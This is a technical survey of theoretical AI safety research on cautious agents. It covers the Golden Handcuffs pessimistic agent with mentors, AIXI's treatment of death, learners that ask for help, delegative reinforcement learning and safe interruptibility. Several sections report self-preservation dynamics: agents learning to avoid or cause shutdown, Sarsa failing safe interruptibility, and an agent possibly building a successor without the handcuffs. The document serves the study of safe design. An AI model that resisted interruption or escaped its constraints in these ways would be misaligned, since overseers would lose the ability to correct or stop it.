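Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent maximises expected value, as AIXI does, but a single change to the prior makes it cautious. The true environment gives only rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's models may also predict a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects more of them, so it has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new. The name refers to job benefits that an employee forfeits by leaving.

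Suppose the agent at the lever believes that a bad lever leads to −L forever. Pulling is then worth p − L(1 − p), and the agent pulls only if

p > (L + 0.6) / (L + 1)

With L = 0 this is AIXI's threshold of 0.6. With L = 100 it is 100.6/101, or about 0.996, so an agent with p = 0.7 stays. Cutting the reward for staying hardly helps a designer who wants the lever pulled, because the threshold is about 0.990 even at a reward of 0. Evidence can lead the agent to pull, but it needs a lot. If a label is nine times as likely on a good lever as on a bad one, an agent that starts at p = 0.7 has to read three such independent labels before it pulls.

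In the original example, the bad lever gives a reward of 0, and a model that predicts 0 does not especially deter the agent. A model that predicts −L can deter the agent even with a small weight. Suppose the good lever has a weight of 0.7, a third model in which pulling leads to −100 forever has a small weight q, and the ordinary bad lever has the rest. Pulling is then worth 0.7 − 100q, which is below 0.6 once q exceeds 0.001. The design therefore depends on the prior always giving enough weight to such punishments.

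### When a mentor takes over

The agent can have several mentors. Unless a mentor's turn is already under way, the agent does the following at each step t:

1. Compute V*, the highest expected value that any policy has under the mixture ξ. If V* is −1 or lower, let a mentor choose this action.
2. In either case, with probability η(t), draw a mentor at random and let him act for the next H(t) steps.
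3. If neither rule has called a mentor, take the action of the optimising policy, which is the policy that achieves V*.

The first rule, the safety trigger, applies when every plan looks dangerous. It does nothing at the lever, because staying is worth 0.6. Suppose instead that the agent would otherwise expect 0.6, but gives weight q to a model in which every future reward is −100, whatever the agent does. V* is then 0.6(1 − q) − 100q, which falls to −1 when q reaches about 1.6 per cent. A mentor then acts, and when a reward of 0 or more arrives, the model's weight drops to 0.

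The second rule provides exploration. For their performance theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen set η(t) = t^(−1/3) and H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)), so the turns become rarer but longer. With γ = 0.99, this schedule gives the following figures.

| Around step | Chance of starting a turn | Length of a turn | Share of steps the mentors take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
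| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

The share of actions chosen by the mentors tends to zero, but they choose most of the actions in the first million steps. A designer could use a faster schedule, though the theorem would then need a new proof.

### Reward ranges and the agent's own end

Most reinforcement learning agents behave the same way if their designer adds a constant to every reward or doubles them all. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that universal agents are an exception. Some programs in the universal prior get stuck and stop producing percepts, and no general procedure can find and remove them. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept may therefore add up to less than 1.

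Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate that it is about to die, meaning it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats death exactly like entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to program this 0 into the agent, because steps that never happen add nothing to the sum of rewards.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, but if the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, death becomes the best. An agent that earns 0.6 per step and can end the interaction by jumping off a cliff will stay, because staying is worth 0.6 and jumping is worth 0. After the subtraction, staying is worth −0.4 and jumping is still worth 0, so the agent jumps. Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain,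 immediate death. They liken the reward range to a setting for the agent's drive to preserve itself.

AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two models that are identical except that one has a 1 per cent chance of ending the interaction at every step. If the agent survives 100 steps, the weight of the dangerous model falls to about 27 per cent, and after 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 per cent. This happens even if the dangerous model is true, because only the agent's death would be evidence against the safe model. The agent still believes that the cliff is dangerous, however, because it has never jumped and would have seen the same things whether the cliff was deadly or harmless.

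The models that predict a punishment of −L behave in the same way. One that predicts it at a constant rate loses weight with every ordinary reward. A model keeps its weight only if it predicts the punishment after some event that hasn't happened yet.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They suggest treating it as ignorance instead, so that a model which stops predicting leaves open what comes next. They replace the incomplete distribution ν with a credal set, which contains every complete probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. To calculate the value of a plan, they use the Choquet integral, which for a total reward f that is never negative is

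∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db = min over p in the credal set of E_p[f]

Here ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the total is at least b. In effect, the agent assigns all the missing probability to the worst continuation it considers possible. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so the result is the same as under the death interpretation.

The two interpretations can disagree when 0 is not a possible reward. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time, and the other half the model makes no further predictions. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Under the death interpretation, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Under the Choquet integral, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, so always taking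 action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent chooses it. If a reward of −100 were also possible, the same policy would be worth −66, so the agent's caution under the Choquet integral depends on the lowest reward it considers possible.

Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent could also be built this way, by keeping the modelled rewards between 0 and 1 and counting every undefined reward as −L. Their main version counts undefined rewards as 0 for simplicity, and they expect the results to hold for any value from −L to 1.

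Neither paper shows that pessimism is the rational response to ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter say their interpretation doesn't justify pessimism. In a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth calls the work one line of evidence that pessimism may be natural and warns against reading safety claims into it. Another post, *Take over my project*, starts from the known result that an algorithm's average performance on inputs drawn from the universal distribution is of the same order as its worst-case performance. Its author speculates that worst-case planning may therefore suit agents with a universal prior, but left the work unfinished. Golden Handcuffs doesn't need such a justification, because the designer adds −L to make the agent safe, whether or not a rational agent would believe in it.

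### Measuring novelty

To show that punishing models keep enough weight, Ebtekar and Cohen need a measure of how new a moment is. They use stopping complexity, which Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. Telling her to take the Nth exit requires about log₂ N bits. "The first exit after the first bridge" is a short instruction however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because she can't know in time which exit that is.

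A stopping program for a moment in an agent's history reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at that moment, without looking at anything later. The moment's stopping complexity is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The first pull of a lever has a low stopping complexity even if it comes after a billion steps, whereas an unremarkable step in the middle of a routine takes a long program to pick out.

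Ebtekar and Cohen also define the stopping probability of a history h,

M_stop(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|)

where the sum runs over all programs q that halt exactly at h, and |q| is the length of q. If somebody wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, this would be the chance that it halted at that moment. A program can halt only once on any one history, so the stopping probabilities along a history add up to at most 1. No more than a thousand moments in the agent's whole life can therefore have a stopping probability of one in a thousand or more.

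An event E is again a test that a program can apply to the history, and K(E) is the length of the shortest program for it. A stopping program needs the test and the number n to halt when E happens for the nth time, so the stopping complexity of that moment is at most K(E) + K(n), up to a constant, where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n.

### Why the optimising policy never goes first

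The safety theorem states that, for some constant C, the safety trigger applies whenever M_stop(h) is at least C/(L + 1). When the optimising policy acts, it never chooses an action that would raise the stopping probability to that level.

1. The universal prior is equivalent to running a program of random bits and treating its output as the world.
2. Some of these programs begin with a fixed instruction i and continue with two random programs, w and q. The instruction tells the machine to let w produce the observations and rewards while q reads the history. If q halts, every reward from then on is −L.
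3. The random bits begin with i with probability 2^(−|i|). The programs w range over every possible world, so together they fit the past exactly as well as the whole prior does. The probability that q halts exactly now is M_stop(h). The agent must therefore give a probability of at least 2^(−|i|) × M_stop(h) to the punishment starting now.
4. If the punishment starts now, the agent's value is −L. Otherwise it is at most 1. It follows that V* ≤ 1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−|i|) × M_stop(h), which is −1 or lower once M_stop(h) reaches 2^(|i|+1)/(L + 1). The constant C is therefore 2^(|i|+1).
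5. The same calculation works if the history includes the action the agent is about to take. An action that makes the moment this novel is worth −1 or less. Whenever the optimising policy is allowed to act, it has an action worth more than −1, and it takes the best one.

For example, suppose the instruction i is 10 bits long and a random program would halt at the present moment with probability 1/1000. The agent then has to give the punishment a probability of about one in a million. If L is about two million, that probability is high enough to make the agent call a mentor.

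The corollary applies this to events. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a slightly different constant C, the optimising policy never triggers E until a mentor has done so. Like the 2020 agent, this one avoids such events without anybody writing the tests for them, but the guarantee is stronger in two ways. It holds with certainty instead of high probability, and the weight of the true environment doesn't appear in it, because the proof attaches the punishment to every possible world at once and not only to a copy of the true one.

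A mentor who triggers E once sets a precedent, but a larger L can cover later occurrences too. The optimising policy can trigger E for the nth time only if

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K(E) − C)

To prevent the agent from causing the event a second time, the designer needs an L about five times as large as for the first, and about 120 times as large for the tenth. A larger L also matters if the event happens without the agent causing it. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent then immediately hands control to a mentor, who can take precautions or switch it off. But the safety trigger covers only one step at a time. If the next reward isn't negative, the optimising policy may take over again, unless L is large enough that the second and third steps after the event also count as novel.

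In principle, E can even be "an action that no mentor would ever take". If the mentors are short programs, the agent will never take such an action. But the programs would have to be very short, because a test that needs a kilobyte (8,000 bits) would require an L of about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

### Keeping up with the best mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent learns to do at least as well as its mentors. They assume that the agent's models include the true environment and that true rewards are never negative. For any margin ε, they count the steps among the first T at which some mentor's policy is worth at least ε more than the agent's own. The expected number grows more slowly than

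T^(2/3 + ε)

and they describe the result as regret of this order against the best mentor. If one ignores ε and the constants, the agent may fall short at 10,000 of its first million steps and at a million of its first billion, so the share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

At each step, the theorem compares the agent with the best mentor among those with a non-negligible chance of being drawn. If one pilot is better at landing and another at flying through storms, the agent has to match the first when landing and the second in storms. As with Mentee, the comparison starts from the history the agent has reached, so it leaves out anything the agent has already lost.

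This is possible because the agent sees during the random turns what the mentors' policies lead to. The sum of its squared prediction errors over its whole life is limited, so it eventually predicts accurately what it would earn by following any of the mentors. Since it plans for the highest expected value, it then does at least as well as the mentors, apart from the steps on which it lets them act. The turns have to become longer because a mentor's strategy may take a long time to produce high rewards. After a million steps, a turn covers about 90 per cent of the discounted future, and after a billion steps about 97 per cent.

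The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the steps taken up by turns against the errors the agent makes while it knows little about the mentors. Suppose the chance of starting a turn falls as t^(−a). The turns then take up a number of steps that grows roughly as T^(1−a), while the bound on the errors grows as T^(2a). If a is too small, the turns take up too many steps, and if it is too large, the agent learns too slowly. Both quantities grow at the same rate, roughly T^(2/3), when a is 1/3.

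The safety trigger adds only a fixed cost. The expected number of steps at which it applies, over the agent's whole life, is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. Each time the agent expects a negative reward with some probability and doesn't get one, the models that predicted it lose weight. The probabilities that the agent gives to a negative or missing reward at the next step add up to at most ln(1/w) over its life. Because −L is so bad, a discounted probability of about 1/L can be enough to bring the value down to −1, which is why the bound grows with L. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent also worries about later steps.

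### The price of a large L

Safety requires a large L, but every increase in L raises the possible number of deferrals. Consider an event that takes 20 bits to describe, and ignore the constant C. L then has to be 2²⁰, or about a million. If the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, ln(1/w) is about 693, and with γ = 0.99 the bound is

1,048,576 × 100 × 693 ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ steps

At one step per second, this would take about 2,300 years. With L = 100, the bound would be about 7 million steps, or 80 days.

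This is only an upper bound. The proof allows for evidence that arrives as slowly as possible, but a single non-negative reward may refute many models at once. The corollary also gives a rough lower limit. Each step is an event of the form "the agent acts for the nth time", which has a short description when n is low. If the test for "the agent acts" took no bits, the mentors would have to take about the first 6,500 steps, and each bit the test does take roughly halves this number. The two limits leave a range from hundreds or thousands of steps to tens of billions, and nobody has narrowed it.

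Twenty bits is very little information, less than three typed characters. Each further bit doubles both L and the bound, so a 30-bit event would allow about 7 × 10¹³ deferrals. L also grows with the constant C, which depends on the choice of universal machine and includes the length of the instruction i, which has to set up two programs and a punishment. If C were 100, the 20-bit event would require an L of about 10³⁶.

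The designers could save bits by typing a test for some disaster into the agent's first observation, because the definition of stopping complexity lets a stopping program use anything in the history. A short program could then read the test and halt when the history first passes it. A modest L would then protect against disasters with long descriptions, but only those the designers can write tests for.

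The performance bound weakens even more as L grows, because some of its terms contain L². With one mentor, γ = 0.99, a 1,000-bit environment and L = 100, the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls is larger than the number of steps until about step 2 × 10²². Until then it rules nothing out, since no squared shortfall can exceed 1. If L is a million, it rules nothing out until after step 10⁴⁶. These figures may reflect a loose proof more than a slow agent, but they mean that a designer can't use the theorem to choose L.

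### From the theorem to a usable agent

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, since it plans with the universal prior. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it would still be very slow if designers limited the time and memory of its models, as Cohen and Hutter did. Counting undefined rewards as −L has a small theoretical advantage. Wyeth and Hutter's results imply that a program can then approximate the agent's initial value from below, which is generally impossible if some rewards are negative and undefined ones count as 0. Such an approximation still doesn't show how close it is to the true value.

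Ebtekar and Cohen place more hope in neural networks. Some researchers think deep learning succeeds because it approximates Solomonoff's method of prediction well. If they are right, existing training methods might be adapted to Golden Handcuffs, and others have already trained networks to be pessimistic in a different context. With a large L, such a network would have to estimate very small probabilities accurately. If L is a million, a one-in-a-million chance of permanent punishment lowers the agent's expected value by one unit, more than it could ever gain by pulling a good lever. An estimator that can't tell this chance from zero, or from one in a thousand, would make the agent either reckless or unable to act without a mentor. The chance is especially hard to estimate from data because the punishment never occurs.

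No experiment has tested the design. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether designers can find a level of caution that suits real tasks. They add that theory is still needed to identify possible failures and to predict whether a good result will carry over to new conditions. Even a small test would be informative. For instance, running the agent in the maze with traps that Cohen and colleagues used for Mentee could show how quickly deferrals increase with L when the agent has only a few thousand models.

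Like the 2020 agent, this one refuses good novelty along with bad. If an event requires superhuman performance, no mentor will bring it about, so an agent with a large enough L won't either. A medical agent could match the best doctor on its panel at every step and still be unable to give the first dose of a new drug, even if it had good reason to think the drug would work. The agent can outperform its mentors only through actions and results that don't stand out in any simple way, such as making the usual choices more consistently.

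More capable or more adventurous mentors would let the agent do more. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, might establish that such mentors are safe. But each added mentor can weaken the agent's protection, because the corollary covers only events that no mentor has caused. With ten pilots as mentors, the agent's limits depend on the boldest pilot.

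The theorem also assumes that mentors stay safe in situations that the optimising policy or another mentor has led them into. Ebtekar and Cohen regard whether they do as an open question. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop that successor.

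## Learners that ask for help: what safety costs in queries

The bounds on how often the Golden Handcuffs agent needs its mentors are very loose, partly because its guarantees cover every computable environment. Two lines of research get explicit query rates by restricting the environments. A query is a step on which the agent asks its mentor what to do.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that sees an input at each step, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or queries the mentor. After a query, it does what the mentor would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability that step t causes no catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm of any kind, given that none has happened before. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

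μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

Small risks compound quickly when payoffs are multiplied. With a payoff of 0.999 at every step, the agent has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Most theory of online learning, in which performance counts from the first step, requires only that the average regret per step go to zero. That isn't enough here, because an agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, loses an average of only 0.00001 per step but has about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues therefore want both the total regret and the share of steps that need a query to go to zero as T grows.

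Total risk can't shrink as time passes, so this limit compares agents with different planned lifetimes. The designer gives an agent that will run for a million steps stricter settings than one that will run for 10,000 steps, strict enough that its total risk is lower.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns about danger only by watching the mentor.

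### Carrying knowledge between similar inputs

To learn from the mentor without asking about every input, the agent has to apply his answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x and x′ are two inputs and π^m is the mentor's policy, then

|μₜ(x, π^m(x)) − μₜ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

for some constant L. In words, doing in one situation what the mentor would do in a similar one is almost as safe as doing what he would do in the situation itself.

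This rules out some versions of the lever. Suppose the mentor pulls one lever and leaves another alone because pulling it would be fatal. Pulling the second lever has a payoff of 0 and leaving it alone has a payoff of 1, so the two levers must be at least 1/L apart, which means a fatal lever can't look almost exactly like one the mentor pulls. The agent must be able to measure how far a new input is from those it has stored, but it doesn't need to know L or how the inputs are encoded.

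### Why a few queries are not enough

Even with this assumption, the agent can't in general be both safe and self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in some environments the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to.

The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and divides this interval into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in its middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so a query in one section reveals nothing about the others.

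With 100 million steps, 10,000 queries, a million sections and L = 1, the agent can query in at most 1 per cent of the sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, and it picks the risky action about half the time. Each wrong guess adds at most a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe, but the agent makes about 50 million of them, so its chance of surviving is only about four in a million, even if it knows all the inputs in advance.

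With a million queries, the agent could ask once in every section and survive. But in another environment, with ten million sections, it would survive only about a third of the time, and over longer lifetimes the worst case gets worse for any query budget that grows more slowly than T. In these worst cases, the number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, wrong guesses would do so little harm that even an agent that always guessed wrong would have at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving.

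### Mentors the agent can learn to predict

The mentor in this proof is unpredictable because every combination of safe actions is possible. Learning theory has two standard measures of how hard a class of policies is to learn. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign the two actions in every possible combination. It is 1 for doctors who operate on every spot above a certain size, because no such doctor would operate on the smaller of two spots and leave the larger. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner, even if the learner hears the right answer after every guess. It is infinite for the same doctors, because the adversary can keep choosing sizes ever closer to the unknown limit.

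The positive result of Plaut and colleagues requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that are not too concentrated. The second condition, smoothness, means that no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. These are the conditions under which ordinary online learning works. The agent must also know the class of policies the mentor's policy belongs to. It then does the following:

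1. Keep a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and draw one at random according to the weights.
2. Look for a stored input, within a set distance of the present one, at which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If there is none, query the mentor and store his answer.
3. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. At random steps, query the mentor anyway and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with him.

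The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. A mistake adds at most L times the set distance to the chance of catastrophe. For example, if the doctor operates on spots above a certain size, the agent's mistakes will mostly concern spots near that size, where local generalization guarantees that both choices are almost equally safe. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the agent would have to avoid mistakes entirely, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

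When the agent reaches the lever, it has no stored example of anyone pulling one, so it asks first. If the mentor leaves the lever alone, the agent won't pull that lever or any other until it has seen the mentor pull a similar one. Mentee, by contrast, might still pull the lever if its own prior favoured doing so.

If n numbers describe each input, the regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with one-dimensional inputs that runs for a million steps would make 100,000 queries and have a 1 per cent higher chance of catastrophe than its mentor. How safe the agent is therefore depends on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can perform a high-stakes task with almost perfect safety, it may be better not to give that task to an AI.

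### Irreversible worlds

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. In the 2024 model, the agent's actions also don't determine what it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can never leave. The agent has to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor without being reset.

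Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each runs for T steps from the same starting state. Unlike the guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent, a bound on this regret counts what the agent has already lost. Suppose the mentor stays at a bad lever for 1,000 steps without pulling it and earns 600. An agent that pulls the lever at the first step and earns nothing has a regret of 600.

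Local generalization now requires that doing in one state what the mentor would do in a similar one leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. The conditions on the mentor's policies stay the same, but the smoothness condition becomes harder to meet, because a world in which an action leads to one exact state puts all the probability on that state. Such a world generally needs the stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension.

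The proof consists of three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. In one example, the states are one-dimensional, L = 1, the lifetime is 100 million steps, and the class of mentors has Littlestone dimension 10.

1. A learner that hears the mentor's answer after every step makes at most 10 mistakes. If it hears the answer only at about a million randomly chosen steps, the expected number of mistakes rises by at most a factor of 100, to 1,000.
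2. The distance check, set to 0.0001, limits the harm from each mistake to 0.0001. The total added risk is then at most 0.1.
3. In a Markov decision process, this harm is a shift in the probabilities of the next state. The shifts add up to at most 0.1 over the agent's life, so at any step the agent's chances of being in various states differ from the mentor's by at most 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, and a similar condition on how rewards vary between states, the agent loses at most about 10 million in total, or 0.1 per step.

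In the third step, the proof multiplies the total risk by the number of time steps, because a single mistake can deprive the agent of reward for the rest of its life. The total risk therefore has to be small.

Both regret and queries grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Golden Handcuffs has a regret exponent of about 2/3, but it measures regret from the position the agent has reached. The table shows the share of steps that need a query, which is also the average regret per step, ignoring constants and logarithms.

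| Dimensions of the state | Share at 1 million steps | Share at 1 trillion steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 32% | 10% | 10²⁴ |
| 20 | 72% | 52% | 10⁸⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 87% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent has to collect examples throughout the state space, and the number of small regions in that space grows exponentially with its dimension. A robot that described its surroundings with 100 numbers would need supervision almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are barely below T for large n, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could improve them considerably.

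They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, and the agent must observe the state completely and measure distances between states perfectly. The last requirement is close to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that measures distance by size alone will wrongly treat the two spots as similar, so the encoding has to place them far apart.

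### Delegating to an adviser

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) requires more of the person who helps, called the advisor, but its agent can learn to do much better than the advisor. The environments are Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it.

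She defines a trap as an action that lowers the value the agent can expect in the long run, as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In every state, the adviser must meet two conditions:

- He never takes an action that is a trap.
- He takes some action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than ε.

The agent divides its lifetime into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis according to the current weights, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise, it delegates the step to the adviser and learns from the adviser's action. It discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η, because an unlikely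 hypothesis could otherwise make it delegate forever.

Suppose the two hypotheses about the lever start with equal weight. If the lever is good, the adviser pulls it with a probability of 5 per cent at each step, and if it is bad, he never does. When the agent draws the hypothesis that the lever is good, its best action is to pull, but pulling is unsafe under the other hypothesis, so it delegates. If the adviser pulls, the agent receives a reward of 1 from then on. If he does not, the weight of the good-lever hypothesis falls slightly. With η = 0.01, the agent discards that hypothesis after 90 delegations without a pull. If the lever is good, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the agent wrongly does so.

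The general proof bounds the number of delegations in the same way. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, and each delegation removes at least roughly ηε of it in expectation, so the expected number of delegations is at most ln N / (ηε), up to a constant. For the lever, this gives about 1,400, although 90 are enough.

With the best settings, the regret per step is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the designer raises 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks, from 10,000 steps to 100 million, the bound on regret falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations grows only tenfold. The designer has to choose γ in advance, because the agent's settings depend on it.

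The bound on regret for each hypothesis contains the fourth root of N⁶, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, that factor alone makes the bound useless until 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 10¹⁸, unless the unspecified constant in the theorem is very small. Plaut and colleagues (2025) write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but her theorem has no explicit term for that number, and she leaves bounds of that kind to later work.

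### What the mentor has to guarantee

| | Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor's safety | No minimum, but the agent is about as safe as he is | Never enters a trap |
| Mentor's skill | No minimum | Sometimes acts optimally, in every state |
| What the agent knows beforehand | The class of possible mentor policies, and distances between states | N full descriptions of world and adviser |
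| States | Infinitely many | Finitely many |
| Reward in the long run | Close to the mentor's, or better | Close to the best possible |

Kosoy's adviser can be unskilled. Suppose one of ten slot machines always pays 1, the others pay nothing, and the adviser picks machines at random. No machine is a trap, so he meets both conditions for any ε below 0.1. He earns 0.1 on average, as would an agent that always delegated, but Kosoy's agent eventually earns close to 1. The agent in the 2025 extension never observes its rewards and can only imitate the mentor, so it would not learn from them which machine pays.

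If the adviser breaks the second condition, the agent usually misses an opportunity. When the adviser never touches a good lever, the agent concludes that the lever is bad and keeps its 0.6. Breaking the first condition is worse, because the agent treats everything the adviser might do as safe. As with the earlier mentors, this condition also has to hold in situations that the agent creates. An adviser who has never seen a nuclear reactor might act sensibly at home but not at the controls of one that the agent has just built. Kosoy informally proposes that the adviser keep a diary of his reasoning and that the agent continue it, so that he can understand a plan before he has to take it over.

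### Where the first adviser's knowledge comes from

A human adviser knows about many traps from earlier generations, who learned about some of them without any adviser. Kosoy suspects that this worked because the world is favourable to a sequence of learners, each more powerful than the one before. The sequence might run from evolution to humanity as a whole, then to a single person or small group, and perhaps then to an AI. The weakest learner rarely falls into traps. Once it has explored for a while, the next can start from what it learned and rarely falls into traps either, and so on up the sequence.

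In a favourable world, learners gain the knowledge they need to avoid a trap before they reach it. Early experimenters with electricity could not have shown that their work wouldn't destroy the world, but it was harmless. By the time physicists were building an atomic bomb, they knew enough to ask whether it might ignite the atmosphere. The two lever environments are not favourable in this sense, because no amount of earlier experience would show which lever is fatal.

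Kosoy has not proved a theorem about such worlds, and she worries that the condition may only amount to assuming that the agent's prior is learnable. It is also hard to tell whether the real world meets the condition. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that it does, because nobody would be around to report extinction, and most of the learners in the sequence had little power to cause a global disaster.

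### What the restrictions give up

These agents aren't guaranteed to do well in every computable environment, so the theorem that agents with such a guarantee end up destroyed or incapacitated doesn't apply to them. Designers can compare an agent with its mentor from the first step and see how its need for help depends on the length of its life, the number of hypotheses or the dimension of the state.

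In exchange, the designers have to know that the real environment belongs to the restricted class. AIXI assumes only that the world is computable, which is much easier to defend than assuming that one of N hypotheses is exactly right or that fatal levers never resemble harmless ones. The agent also can't check these assumptions safely, because it could discover that one is false by causing a catastrophe.

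The agents in the work of Plaut and colleagues also generalise less well than a universal agent. In the environment where the agent must label each time step as prime or composite, the natural state is the step number. Each new number is at least 1 away from all earlier ones, which is more than the set distance beyond which the agent asks for help, so it queries its mentor at every step. AIXI could learn the rule from examples, because a short program can test for primes.

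## Whether exploring agents can be stopped and corrected

The agents that ask for help choose when to hand over control. An operator may also need to take control unasked, for example by pressing a stop button, and a learning agent can come to treat the button as an obstacle. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes a collection of small test environments, explains that if being off brings a return of 0, an agent can do better by preventing shutdown when it expects a positive return from continuing, or by causing shutdown when it expects a negative one. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats the problem as one part of corrigibility, which means building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes in constructing it.

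### Interruptions the agent does not learn from

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it 0. Ignoring the time the robot spends going out, outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator only meant to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions unintentionally changed the task it learns to do.

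Armstrong had earlier proposed paying an agent compensation for the reward that an interruption costs it. The 2016 method instead makes the interruption a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it doesn't look like part of the task:

actual policy = θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (agent's own policy)

Here I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because the operator has pressed the button, and θ is the probability that the agent's machinery then carries it out. The interruption policy might be to stop moving or to step back from a cliff.

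An agent is safely interruptible if, for every interruption policy and every rule about when to interrupt, there is a schedule of θ rising to 1 under which the agent's own policy still becomes asymptotically optimal on the histories that the interruptions helped produce. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. The property has a strong and a weak form, matching the two forms of asymptotic optimality.

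An agent that plans for interruptions fails this test. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, with γ = 0.5, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to a second location for a reward of 1 per step. At the second location, the operator interrupts at least half the time and forces an action with a reward of 0. Moving would be worth 1 without interruptions but is worth at most 0.875 with them, so the agent stays where it is and the operator never gets another chance to interrupt it.

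Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, differ on this point. Both keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state, and after every step they adjust the estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next action. For that next action, Q-learning uses the one with the highest value in the table, while Sarsa uses the one actually taken, even if the operator forced it. Sarsa therefore lowers its estimate for the second place, and Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong form and that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak form. Sarsa can be fixed with a small change, which is to update the table after an interruption with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

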